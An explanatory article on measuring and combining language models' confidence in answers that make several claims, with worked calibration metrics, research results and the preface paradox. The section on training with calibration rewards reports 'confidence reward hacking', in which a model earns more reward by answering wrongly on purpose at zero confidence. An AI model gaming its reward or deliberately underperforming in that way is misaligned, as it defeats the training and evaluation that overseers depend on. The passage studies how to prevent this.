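# Calibrated confidence in answers that make several claims

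## What is calibrated confidence, and why is one claim the simple case?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluently whether or not their statements are true. Readers who cannot check every statement need some sign of which ones to trust. This sign is usually the probability that a statement is correct, called its confidence. Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often statements are true. For example, about 70% of the statements given 70% confidence are true.

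Suppose a user asks a model when a little-known nineteenth-century botanist was born, and the model answers 1841 with 80% confidence. That answer makes one claim, meaning a statement that someone can check as true or false by itself, and the 80% means there is a four in five chance that the year is right. Then the user writes "Tell me about her life" and gets three paragraphs, with a birthplace, a teacher, a marriage, two expeditions, a list of plants and a date of death. A confidence of 80% in this answer could mean the chance that every claim is true, or the share of the claims that the reader should expect to be true. These can differ widely, since an answer that is mostly right may still be almost certain to contain an error. Under either reading, the reader can't tell from the figure whether to doubt the marriage or the expeditions.

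Calibration research developed around single-claim answers, whose correctness depends on one checkable claim. Its measures and most of its results concern these answers, and work on multi-claim answers starts from the same tools.

### Three measures on ten claims

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, say that a confidence score should be calibrated and should rank correct answers above incorrect ones. Ranking depends only on the order of the scores, so a model that puts 97% on every true claim and 96% on every false one ranks them perfectly, even if half of its claims are false.

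To see how researchers measure the two properties, suppose the user asks ten separate questions about the botanist, and the model answers each with one claim and its confidence in that claim. Six of the ten claims are true.

| Stated confidence | Claims | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy within each group. In the 90% group, four claims out of five are true, so accuracy is 80% and the gap is 0.10. The 50% group has no gap. In the 20% group, one claim out of three is true, so the gap is 0.13. Weighting each gap by the group's share of the claims gives an ECE of 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.09. A lower ECE means better calibration. Real models produce many different confidence values, so evaluators sort them into bins, often ten of equal width, and the result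 depends somewhat on where the bin boundaries are.

The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is computed without grouping the claims. It is the average squared difference between each confidence and the outcome (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one), and lower is again better. A true claim at 90% contributes 0.01 and a false one contributes 0.81. The ten squared differences add up to 2.07, so the Brier score is 0.207.

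AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only ranking. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) defines it as the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. Six true and four false claims make 24 pairs. The true claim has the higher confidence in 14 of them and ties in 7, which gives 17.5 out of 24, or 0.73, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

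A second model reports 60%, its average accuracy, on every claim. All ten claims fall into one group, where confidence and accuracy are both 60%, so the ECE is zero. Every pair of claims is tied in confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5. A third model ranks the claims in the same order as the first but reports only 99%, 98% or 97%.

| Confidence reported | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 50%, 20% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.73 |
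| 60% on every claim | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 99%, 98%, 97% | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.73 |

Someone who looked only at ECE would pick the second model, even though it doesn't help in deciding which of the ten claims to look up. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) use this constant predictor to argue that calibration is too weak a standard by itself. They add that calibration depends on both the model and the set of questions, so a model that is perfectly calibrated on a whole test can be badly calibrated on one topic within it.

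The Brier score reflects both faults because it has a part for each. For the first model in the table, the score of 0.207 is 0.240 for the spread of the outcomes, which no choice of confidence can change, plus 0.010 for miscalibration, minus 0.043 for resolution, the extent to which accuracy differs between the groups. The constant predictor has no miscalibration and no resolution. The distinction also matters for real models. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares confidence based on a model's own statements, its internal activity and the agreement between its repeated answers. Their ECEs were 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043, too close to tell apart, yet agreement had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. Those pooled figures cover somewhat different questions for each signal, so the comparison is rough.

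The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting their true probability. This matters when researchers train models on it. If a claim has a 70% chance of being true, a model that reports a confidence of q has an expected penalty of 0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q². That penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for reporting either 50% or 90%, and 0.30 for reporting 100%. For any true probability p, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is smallest when q equals p. This result depends on squaring the distance between confidence and outcome. With the unsquared distance, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%, so the model would score better by exaggerating its confidence.

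### Where the confidence comes from

Researchers get a confidence figure out of a model in three main ways, and each measures something slightly different.

A model generates text one token, or small fragment, at a time, and computes a probability for every possible token at each step. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter "B" can serve directly as confidence in option B. For free text, a common variant is P(True): the researcher shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and divides the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". Companies often withhold these probabilities from outside users. The probabilities also depend on wording, so the probability of a single fact is split between "1841" and "in the year 1841". Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, distorts them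 too. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after instruction tuning on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points on average, while ECE rose by 0.13.

Sampling consistency measures confidence without access to the inside of the model. The researcher asks the same question ten or twenty times with some randomness switched on, groups the answers by meaning, and uses the share that agree as the confidence. If 1841 comes back in 16 of 20 samples, confidence in 1841 is 80%. The method requires a separate run for each sample and assumes that variation between samples reflects doubt about the fact. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) show in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* that picking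 the most frequent answer and quoting its frequency in the same samples overstates confidence, because the answer's lead is partly due to chance. They instead choose the answer on one batch of samples and measure its frequency on another. They also point out a deeper limit that this doesn't fix, which is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

Verbal confidence is what a model writes about its own certainty, either as a number or as a word such as "probably". It is popular because it takes one run and works with any chatbot, but it depends on how the question is presented. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models identical answers, sometimes as the model's own reply and sometimes as part of the user's message. Confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, by 16 to 27 points on average depending on how they asked for it. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026),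 in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, held the answers fixed and asked for confidence in differently worded but equivalent ways. Changing the wording alone moved between 4% and 9% of answers across an 80% threshold. A system that shows only answers above 80% would therefore show or hide some answers depending on how the prompt was worded.

### What one claim makes simple

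All of the arithmetic above requires an outcome that is either 0 or 1, which a single claim provides. Huang, Liu and colleagues point out in *Calibrating Long-form Generations From Large Language Models* that a long answer often has no such outcome, because it can be partly correct, and methods built on a true-or-false verdict can't represent that. With one claim, it is also clear what the confidence figure covers. For a biography, someone first has to split the text into claims and then decide how to combine the doubts about each one.

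Single questions usually come with an answer key that most people accept, though the keys contain some errors. Meyer and colleagues tested two models on 100 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, and checked every apparent error by hand. One key credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, but the model's answer of eight was right. Correcting such errors and dropping a disputed question about the origin of French fries raised accuracy from 86% to 91% for one model and from 88% to 92% for the other. When a confident correct answer is marked wrong, it counts as overconfidence in the calibration figures. These errors were fairly quick to fix, but checking claims from longer answers was harder. When the same researchers had an automated judge check 100 claims from short biographies against Wikipedia, it marked 20 as contradicted, and they overturned 15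 of those verdicts.

A single claim is also easier to use in training. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If the output is one claim with one confidence, the score applies to that claim. But a single score for a biography with thirty claims and one wrong date does not show which sentence lowered the score.

A long response can still be a single-claim answer. A model may write two pages of algebra before stating that a ball lands after 3.2 seconds, but the grader may check only the 3.2. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering*, studied 685,000 responses of this type, from up to 20 open models on seven sets of science and mathematics questions. "Long-form" in their title refers to the reasoning. They chose multiple-choice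 and numerical questions because a human or automated judge of free text would have mixed its own errors with errors in the model's confidence. In this setting, agreement between ten samples was well calibrated even on hard problems with many steps. Stated confidence and P(True) were mostly near the top of the scale whether or not the answer was right. Another method, which multiplies confidence across the tokens of a response, failed because the product shrinks to nearly zero over a long text, for right and wrong answers alike.

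### How well models do on one claim

Much of the current research agenda dates from 2022 and 2023. Mielke and colleagues (2022) used an auxiliary model to estimate a chatbot's uncertainty. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained a model to write probabilities that tracked its accuracy, and Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that models could to some degree evaluate their own answers through P(True). Tian and colleagues (2023) reported that for instruction-tuned assistants, asking them to state their confidence worked better than reading token probabilities. That result has not held everywhere. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had six assistants rate every option of a multiple-choice question, including the wrong ones, stated percentages had a higher ECE than P(True) for all six.

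The best recent models do quite well on short questions. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 new multiple-choice questions and asked each model to state its confidence in each answer as a percentage. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, word-for-word recall of books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Someone who guesses among four options and reports 25% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was among the newer models tested and scored 0.367.

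Models are more overconfident on harder material. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes an audit of models that answer questions by searching through evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all of its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%, while Claude Fable 5's confidence varied somewhat more. How many confident answers were wrong depends on the scoring method, but many were wrong under every method the audit tried.

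The evidence is mixed on whether it is better to ask a model for its confidence or to sample it repeatedly, though some of these papers suggest the question is more settled. Matta and colleagues tested a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, with 16 samples per question. Sampling reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.56 for the verbal method and 0.60 for the token-based method. In the semantic-sampling study, Wang and colleagues found that their held-out version had a lower calibration error than verbal confidence for most combinations of five commercial models and three question sets. Meyer and colleagues found the reverse for ranking. Stated confidence reached 0.96 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.94 for Claude Sonnet 5, while agreement with three further samples reached only 0.77 and 0.79.

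Three samples allow only four possible scores, and the two models made only 17 errors between them, so the last result should not carry too much weight. But in six of those errors, including a wrong attribution about a boxer, all three extra samples agreed with the wrong answer. Repeating a question removes errors that come from chance in the sampling, but not those the model makes every time. Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods that work without access to a model's internals and found no overall winner. When a question has one right answer, taking a dozen or more samples looks safer than relying on verbal confidence for most models, though verbal confidence may be catching up in the strongest.

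There is also some evidence that confidence figures do not behave like probabilities even when they are useful. Matta and colleagues compared a model's confidence on two-step questions with its confidence on the second step alone, after they had given it the answer to the first. The full question cannot be easier than the second step, yet sampling gave the full question higher confidence in 31% of cases. Such figures can still help a reader decide what to check, but they are poorly suited to calculations about several claims at once.

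### Training with calibration rewards

Ordinary reinforcement learning for question answering pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge and a confident error costs nothing extra. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the payment. Their method, RLCR, makes the model write a confidence after its answer and subtracts the Brier cost from the reward for correctness:

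reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. If the model's answer has a 70% chance of being right and it reports 70%, the expected reward is 0.70 − 0.21 = 0.49. In general a calibrated answer with probability p of being right earns p², so a likelier answer always earns more, and the model has no reason to give up accuracy for the sake of calibration.

With the Brier term alone, an honest 70% answer would earn −0.21 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero would earn 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call exploiting this gap confidence reward hacking, and they observed it on practical datasets. They prove that the combined reward is safe only as long as the Brier term weighs no more than the term for correctness. If the Brier term weighed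 twice as much, an honest answer to a hard question, with a 30% chance of success, would earn 0.30 − 0.42 = −0.12 on average, which is less than the 0 the model would earn by failing on purpose.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two articles, and removed some of the needed passages so that the model would often have reason for doubt. Their method achieved an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for ordinary reinforcement learning, and an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.50. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 62% against 63%. On six other sets of questions, their method's ECE was 0.21, much better than the 0.46 after ordinary training and the 0.40 of the untrained model, but confidence on this unfamiliar material still differed from accuracy by about 20 points.

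The gain in ranking may not carry over to models that have already been trained to reason. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that fewer than 5% of responses from three such models carried a confidence below 50%. When they applied RLCR to one of the models, ECE fell but AUROC did not improve. This is because reinforcement learning adjusts only the confidence values the model actually produces, and it adjusts less probable values less. A model that almost never writes "30%" gets almost no feedback about when 30% would have been right. It can lower its average confidence by moving between 95% and 85%, which reduces ECE without separating good answers from bad ones. After training, the model's success rate was 39% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was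 only about 10% lower. Wang and colleagues' solution is to first teach the model to use low values, with worked examples spread evenly over the scale.

A small experiment in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) supports this. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of its answers, and its confidence ranked correct answers above incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.55. Cacioli trained it on confidence targets set by how many of ten sampled answers were correct. The planned version of the experiment kept only questions that the model usually got right, which left hardly any low targets, and ranking got worse. Putting the failed questions back, in a run Cacioli labels exploratory, raised AUROC to 0.77, but the model then used just two confidence values, 5% and 95%, and its accuracy on the quiz questions fell by 7.5 points.

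### When one question has several right answers

All of these methods assume that a question has one right answer. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a question has several. Their benchmark, MACE, has 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six right answers, on subjects such as prizes, rivers and political offices. A typical question asks for one person who won a given award between two given years, so the reply is still a single claim that is either true or false.

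In their opening example, a model is asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol and answers "acetaminophen" in 18 of 20 samples, so sampling consistency gives a confidence of 0.9. When asked for a headache drug sold without a prescription, the model is again right in 18 of 20 samples, but it names acetaminophen in 6 and ibuprofen in 12. If its reply is acetaminophen, its confidence is 0.3. The samples disagree because the question has two good answers, but sampling consistency cannot distinguish this from ignorance.

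The effect shows up across the benchmark. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 70B, an open model:

| Right answers per question | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0% | 55.4% | 59.9% | 61.7% |
| Confidence from sampling consistency | 51.3% | 48.9% | 40.2% | 35.9% |
| Verbal confidence | 94.8% | 94.7% | 93.1% | 92.3% |

Confidence estimated from sampling starts close to accuracy but falls to 26 points below it as questions get easier to answer correctly. Verbal confidence barely changes, but it starts more than 45 points too high, so its stability is of little use. Sampling confidence falls more in larger models because they can produce more of the right answers, which spreads their samples more widely. It fell 15 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and under 6 for the 8-billion-parameter one.

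Wang and colleagues propose adding up the token probabilities of all the sampled responses instead of counting agreement with one of them. The total is high when a few answers hold most of the model's probability, even if no single one does. Adding the answers' frequencies would not work, because those always sum to 1. On the full mixture of questions, the new method reaches an AUROC of 0.767, against 0.753 for ordinary consistency. Ordinary consistency reached 0.802 on questions with one right answer, so the new method recovers a little over a quarter of the loss. It also needs token probabilities, which many companies do not release. A request for someone's life story has far more than six good answers, and two accurate biographies may share few sentences, so agreement between whole answers is an even weaker guide there.

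## How do doubts about separate claims combine?

The two readings of "80% confident" in a biography, which Huang and colleagues also distinguish, only loosely limit each other. If the biography makes ten claims and there is an 80% chance that all ten are true, the reader should expect between 80% and 98% of the claims to be true. The figure is 80% if every faulty answer has all ten claims wrong, and 98% if each has only one wrong. If 80% is instead the share of claims that the reader should expect to be true, the chance that all ten are true could be anywhere from zero to 80%. It would be zero if every answer had exactly two errors.

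### A distribution in place of one figure

Huang and colleagues object to both readings. The chance that everything is correct doesn't distinguish a biography with one wrong date from a wholly invented life. The share of correct claims, given alone, doesn't show how sure the model is of that share. They propose that a model divide its confidence among possible scores, in the form "I am x% confident that this answer is y% correct". For the biography, a model might put 60% on all ten claims being true, 30% on nine being true and 10% on eight. The chance that everything is true is then 60%, and the expected share of true claims is 0.6 × 100% + 0.3 × 90% + 0.1 × 80% = 95%. The distribution therefore gives both of the quantities that "80% confident" could mean.

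They also treat correctness as a distribution. Two careful judges may score the same long answer differently, because relevance, clarity and completeness matter as well as factual accuracy.

The model's distribution over scores can come from self-evaluation or self-consistency. In self-evaluation, the model marks its own answer several times, typically on a scale from 0 to 5, and the spread of marks is its confidence. Self-consistency adapts the sampling method to long answers by measuring how similar each further sample is to the original, and the spread of similarities is the confidence. The calibration check then treats each score separately. Among answers for which the model put 30% on a mark of 4, about 30% should actually get a 4. Averaging the gaps between predicted and actual rates over all the marks, with more weight on common ones, gives a version of ECE for long answers.

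Neither method was better on every task. Averaged over GPT-3.5 and four open models, self-consistency had a calibration error of 18% on a set of ambiguous factual questions, against 29% for self-evaluation, and it correlated more strongly with the judged quality of answers (0.47 against 0.16). On news summaries, self-consistency had an error of 65% and self-evaluation 15%, perhaps because two good summaries of the same article can differ a lot. These models are now old, and on most tasks GPT-4 judged the overall quality of answers rather than counting true claims. The framework still helps explain what a confidence figure for a whole answer means.

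### Ten claims at 95%

Suppose the biography makes ten claims, each with 95% confidence, and the model is perfectly calibrated on them. The expected number of true claims is 10 × 0.95 = 9.5. This holds however the errors are related, because each claim always adds 0.95 to the expected number.

The chance that all ten claims are true depends on how their errors are related. If the errors are independent, meaning that an error in one claim makes an error in another neither more nor less likely, the chances multiply. Ten claims that are each 95% likely to be true then have about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of all being true. Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) use this rule in *Toward Epistemic Stability* to warn engineers about machine-written parts lists and procedures. At 90% accuracy per item, a ten-item list contains one error on average but has a 35% chance of containing none.

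Two other cases show how much the answer can vary. In the first, the model confuses the botanist with another woman of the same name in 5% of biographies. All ten claims are wrong in those biographies, and all ten are right in the rest. In the second, half of the biographies contain exactly one wrong claim, which is equally likely to be any of the ten, and the other half contain none. Each claim is true 95% of the time in both cases, so testing the claims separately could not distinguish the two cases.

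| Claims true | Errors independent | Two people confused | Never more than one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 | 60% | 95% | 50% |
| 9 | 32% | 0% | 50% |
| 8 | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 to 7 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| None | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Average number true | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

The chance that all ten are true cannot leave the range from 50% to 95%. The upper limit is the simpler one. All ten claims can be true only if the first is true, so the chance for the whole is no higher than the chance for the first claim. The same goes for every other claim, so the lowest single confidence is the limit. For the lower limit, add up the chances of error, which gives 10 × 5% = 50%. This sum counts a biography with two errors twice and one with three errors three times, so it is at least as large as the chance that a biography contains any error at all. The chance of no error is therefore at least 50%. For claims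 with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

1 − [(1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ)] ≤ chance that all are true ≤ the smallest of p₁, …, pₙ

If the left side is negative, the lower limit is zero. George Boole worked out limits of this kind in the nineteenth century, and they are now usually named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. The biography is at the lower limit when no two errors ever occur together, and at the upper limit when every error occurs in the same few biographies.

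Real errors probably fall somewhere in between. If the model picks the wrong woman 3% of the time, and independent errors account for the rest of each claim's 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten claims are true is about 79%. Freeman and colleagues also warn against taking the product literally, since a model that misreads one requirement tends to get everything that depends on it wrong. They add that such clusters can push the chance of a flawless output below the product, but this is true only if the cascade also makes individual items less accurate. If each item's accuracy stays the same, clustering puts the same number of errors into fewer answers, so more answers have no errors.

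If a biography makes 20 claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, the expected number of true claims is 19. The chance that all 20 are true is 36% if errors are independent, but it can be anywhere from zero to 95% if they aren't. It would be zero if the model made exactly one error in every biography, even though 95% confidence in each claim would still be calibrated.

Calibrated confidence in each claim does not determine the chance that the whole answer is true. That chance also depends on which errors tend to occur together, which cannot be worked out from the separate figures. With ten claims at 95% each, the chance that all are true could be anywhere from 50% to 95%, and with twenty it could be anywhere from 0% to 95%. The range narrows as errors become rarer. If each of ten claims has a 99% chance of being true, the whole answer has at least a 90% chance, and only 90.4% if the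 errors are independent. A method that guarantees a mostly error-free answer without knowing how errors are related therefore needs very high confidence in each claim it keeps.

Small errors in the confidence given to each claim also become larger errors in the confidence that all the claims are true. If an answer makes ten claims at 95% confidence each, but such claims are true only 90% of the time, the expected number of true claims drops from 9.5 to 9, which few readers would notice. The probability that all ten are true drops from 60% to 35% if the claims are independent, and the lower limit without that assumption drops from 50% to zero.

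A different weakness of a calibrated figure for the whole answer is that it does not show which claims are most likely to be wrong. Suppose the model is 99% sure of nine claims about the botanist but only 60% sure of her marriage. The expected number of true claims is 9.51, almost the same as the 9.5 for a biography with ten claims at 95%. If errors are independent, the chance that all ten claims are true is also similar, at 55% compared with 60%. But confirming the marriage raises that chance from 55% to 91%, while confirming any one claim in the biography with ten claims at 95% raises it only from 60% to 63%.

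Someone who needs a single number for several claims can take the product, the minimum or the average of their confidences. The product is the probability that every claim is true if errors are independent, and the minimum is that probability if the errors all coincide. Training methods have used both as signals. The average is the expected share of claims that are true.

### Predicted and observed rates

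In *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared the product rule with what models do. They asked ten models to assess the risk of bias in clinical trials, the chance that flaws in a trial's design or conduct distort its result. The models filled in a questionnaire from Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence. Ten of its 22 questions apply only after certain answers to earlier ones. A model follows the questionnaire's rule for such a question if it answers "not applicable" exactly when its own earlier answers require it.

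The test therefore measures whether answers follow the rules, not whether they are true. A model could misreport every fact about a trial and still follow all ten rules. But the arithmetic is the same as for ten claims. The researchers predicted how often Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B would follow all ten rules by raising each model's average rate to the tenth power. The other predictions below come from the same calculation on their published rates, and the lower limit comes from the formula above.

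| Model | Average per rule | Lower limit for all ten | Product | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.88% | 88.8% | 89.35% | 88.99% |
| GPT 5.1 | 98.34% | 83.4% | 84.59% | 84.03% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.20% | 72.0% | 75.28% | 77.35% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 92.01% | 20.1% | 43.49% | 41.69% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.83% | 0% | 11.90% | 8.80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.18% | 0% | 2.17% | 0.00% |

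The product comes within about three points of the observed rate for these six models. The largest gap among all ten is seven points, for Baichuan M3, a medical model (54% predicted, 47% observed). For the strongest models, the product and the lower limit are less than two points apart, so a good match with the product is not strong evidence of independence. A good match does rule out heavy clustering, which would have put the observed rates well above the product. Gemini 3.1 Pro broke 62 rules across 554 assessments, and its rate of complete consistency implies that these errors fell in 61 different assessments, so two errors almost never occurred together.

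Huang, Tang and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to correlated errors and to the varying number of usable assessments. Uneven difficulty can also matter, because a model that always breaks one particular rule will never follow all ten, even if its average across the rules is high.

In the next stage of the assessment, each model also gave a verdict on each of five areas of the trial, and the researchers checked whether it matched the verdict that the rules derive from the model's own answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts matched 95%, 58%, 88%, 97% and 99% of the time, and all five matched in 46.75% of assessments. Multiplying the five rates predicts 47%, while raising their average to the fifth power predicts 52%. All five verdicts can match in at most 58% of assessments because of the weakest area, which an average would hide.

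### The preface paradox

Philosophers have argued about a version of this problem since the 1960s. In *The Paradox of the Preface* (1965), David Makinson described an author who has checked every statement in a book and believes each one. In the preface, the author apologizes for the mistakes the book surely contains, since books of this kind always contain some. Both attitudes seem reasonable, but they cannot both be right, because if every statement in the book is true, the preface is false.

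This author's beliefs make sense in terms of probability. Someone who is 99% sure of each of 500 statements should expect five errors, and if errors are independent, the chance that the book has none is 0.7%. The puzzle arises when we treat belief as all or nothing and assume that a person who believes each of several claims should also believe that all of them are true.

A related puzzle, the lottery paradox, comes from the philosopher Henry Kyburg. In a fair lottery with 20 tickets and one winner, the statement that a given ticket will lose has a 95% chance of being true. Yet one of the 20 statements must be false, so the chance that all of them are true is zero, the lower limit for 20 claims at 95%. In the preface paradox, an error is very likely but not certain.

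Kyburg replied by giving up the principle about believing things together, and he called excessive attachment to it "conjunctivitis". On this view, the author may believe each statement without believing the whole book. The usual objection is that reasoning depends on combining premises. A historian who accepts ten facts about the botanist will want to draw conclusions from all ten, and without the principle it is unclear when this is allowed. The logician Ernest Adams partly answered this by showing that in a valid argument, the doubt about the conclusion never exceeds the sum of the doubts about the premises. This is the same sum as in the lower limit above, so an argument from two or three nearly certain premises is safe, but one from fifty may not be.

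Other philosophers keep the principle and deny that the author believes everything the paradox requires. Perhaps the author should only think each statement very likely, not believe it outright, but if 99% is not enough for belief, people believe very little. Or perhaps the author should not believe the preface, but that means ignoring the record of every similar book. In 2014, Hannes Leitgeb suggested a milder version, in which publishing a book commits its author only to the great majority of its statements being true. This is compatible with the preface and corresponds to reading a whole-answer figure as the share of its claims that are true.

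Richard Jeffrey wanted to abandon all-or-nothing belief and keep only degrees of belief. The author can then be 99% sure of each statement and nearly sure that the book contains an error, without conflict. David Christensen later defended the related view that logic governs how degrees of belief fit together but does not require outright beliefs to be consistent. The objection is that people need to state things flatly, and degrees of belief alone do not determine when they should.

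The approach based on degrees of belief is the natural one for measuring calibration, since calibration already deals in probabilities. But most chatbot answers consist of unqualified statements. A chatbot that makes thirty of them above a notice that it can make mistakes is in the same position as Makinson's author. The notice may well be true, but it doesn't help the reader choose which statement to check.

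### How well people and models judge combined claims

A reader with a good confidence figure for each claim still has to combine the figures, and people are bad at this. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. About 85% of the students in one test chose the second option, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy, which means judging two claims together to be more probable than one of them alone. Critics such as Gerd Gigerenzer reply that people may take "probable" to mean something like "plausible", and people make fewer errors when the question asks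 how many out of 100 such women fit each description.

An experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel (1973) more closely resembles reading a long answer. People could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, returning the marble after each draw. Most preferred the seven draws, even though that bet had a 48% chance of winning and the single draw had a 50% chance. A high probability for each step seems to make people overestimate the probability of the whole sequence.

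Models now usually get the Linda problem right, but this may be because it is famous. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports a test of Jev, a TypeSafe model that returns probabilities instead of text. In the original version of a similar task, Jev chose the correct option in all 500 runs. In an edited version with the same logic, it chose the wrong option in all 500 runs and gave the correct one an average probability below 3%. Because the 500 runs repeat one question, they show a consistent error on that question, not an error rate across many questions. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports the opposite kind of error, in which OpenAI's o1 answered an altered problem with the solution to the original.

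Recent models mostly stay within the upper limit on a wider set of questions. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested on 50 English items whether models gave two events together a higher probability than one of them alone. Gemini Flash 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did in 5% of cases and Mistral Large in 10%. Haiku's rate rose to 15% in Chinese. Sampling-based confidence seems to do worse, judging by Matta and colleagues' two-step questions.

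These tests don't cover the lower limit, which matters more for long answers because it is the limit that falls as claims accumulate. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, came closer to testing it with the inference that Kyburg criticized. They told 29 models that one person will probably be at a party and that another probably will too, and asked whether it follows that both probably will. It doesn't follow, because if each has a 60% chance of coming, the chance that both come could be as low as 20%.

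On average, the models rejected the inference only 52% of the time. When the premises described one person doing two things instead of two people doing one, the average fell to 39%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 96% to 56%, and Qwen3 14B from 100% to 4%. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemma 4 31B rejected nearly every instance of both versions. GPT-5.4 mini also did well, but it often rejected the valid step from "probably both" to "probably this one", so a tendency to answer no may partly explain its success. Hasan and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the results reflect quick answers. They describe a 2026 study by Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, which asked GPT-5 for numerical ratings and found them more consistent than people's. Perhaps models handle numbers better than the word "probably", though the two studies used different models.

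Another test uses the identity P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B). The lower limit for two claims follows from it, because P(A or B) can't exceed 1. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes work by Zhu and Griffiths in which GPT-4's probabilities systematically broke this identity, much as people's do.

Calibration does not prevent such conflicts. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, point out that a system can give 70% to "the claim is supported" and 60% to "the claim is not supported" in the same case, and that averaging over many cases can hide this. They asked Jev separately about three labels, exactly one of which had to be correct. The three probabilities should have added up to 1, but their sum averaged 1.14. Asking all the questions in one request made no difference. The excess was only about five points per label, and it was visible because the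 three answers could be checked against each other. The same excess on each of ten claims would produce the fall from 60% to 35% in the earlier example.

Claims in a biography often depend on one another. The botanist's expedition, for example, may be likely only if she studied under a certain teacher. The probability of the expedition should then be the average of its probabilities with and without that teacher, weighted by how likely each case is. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether seven frontier models follow this rule, the law of total probability. The least consistent model was about 4.5 times worse than the most consistent. Longer reasoning was not associated with better consistency, and models were more likely to be wrong on items where they stayed inconsistent.

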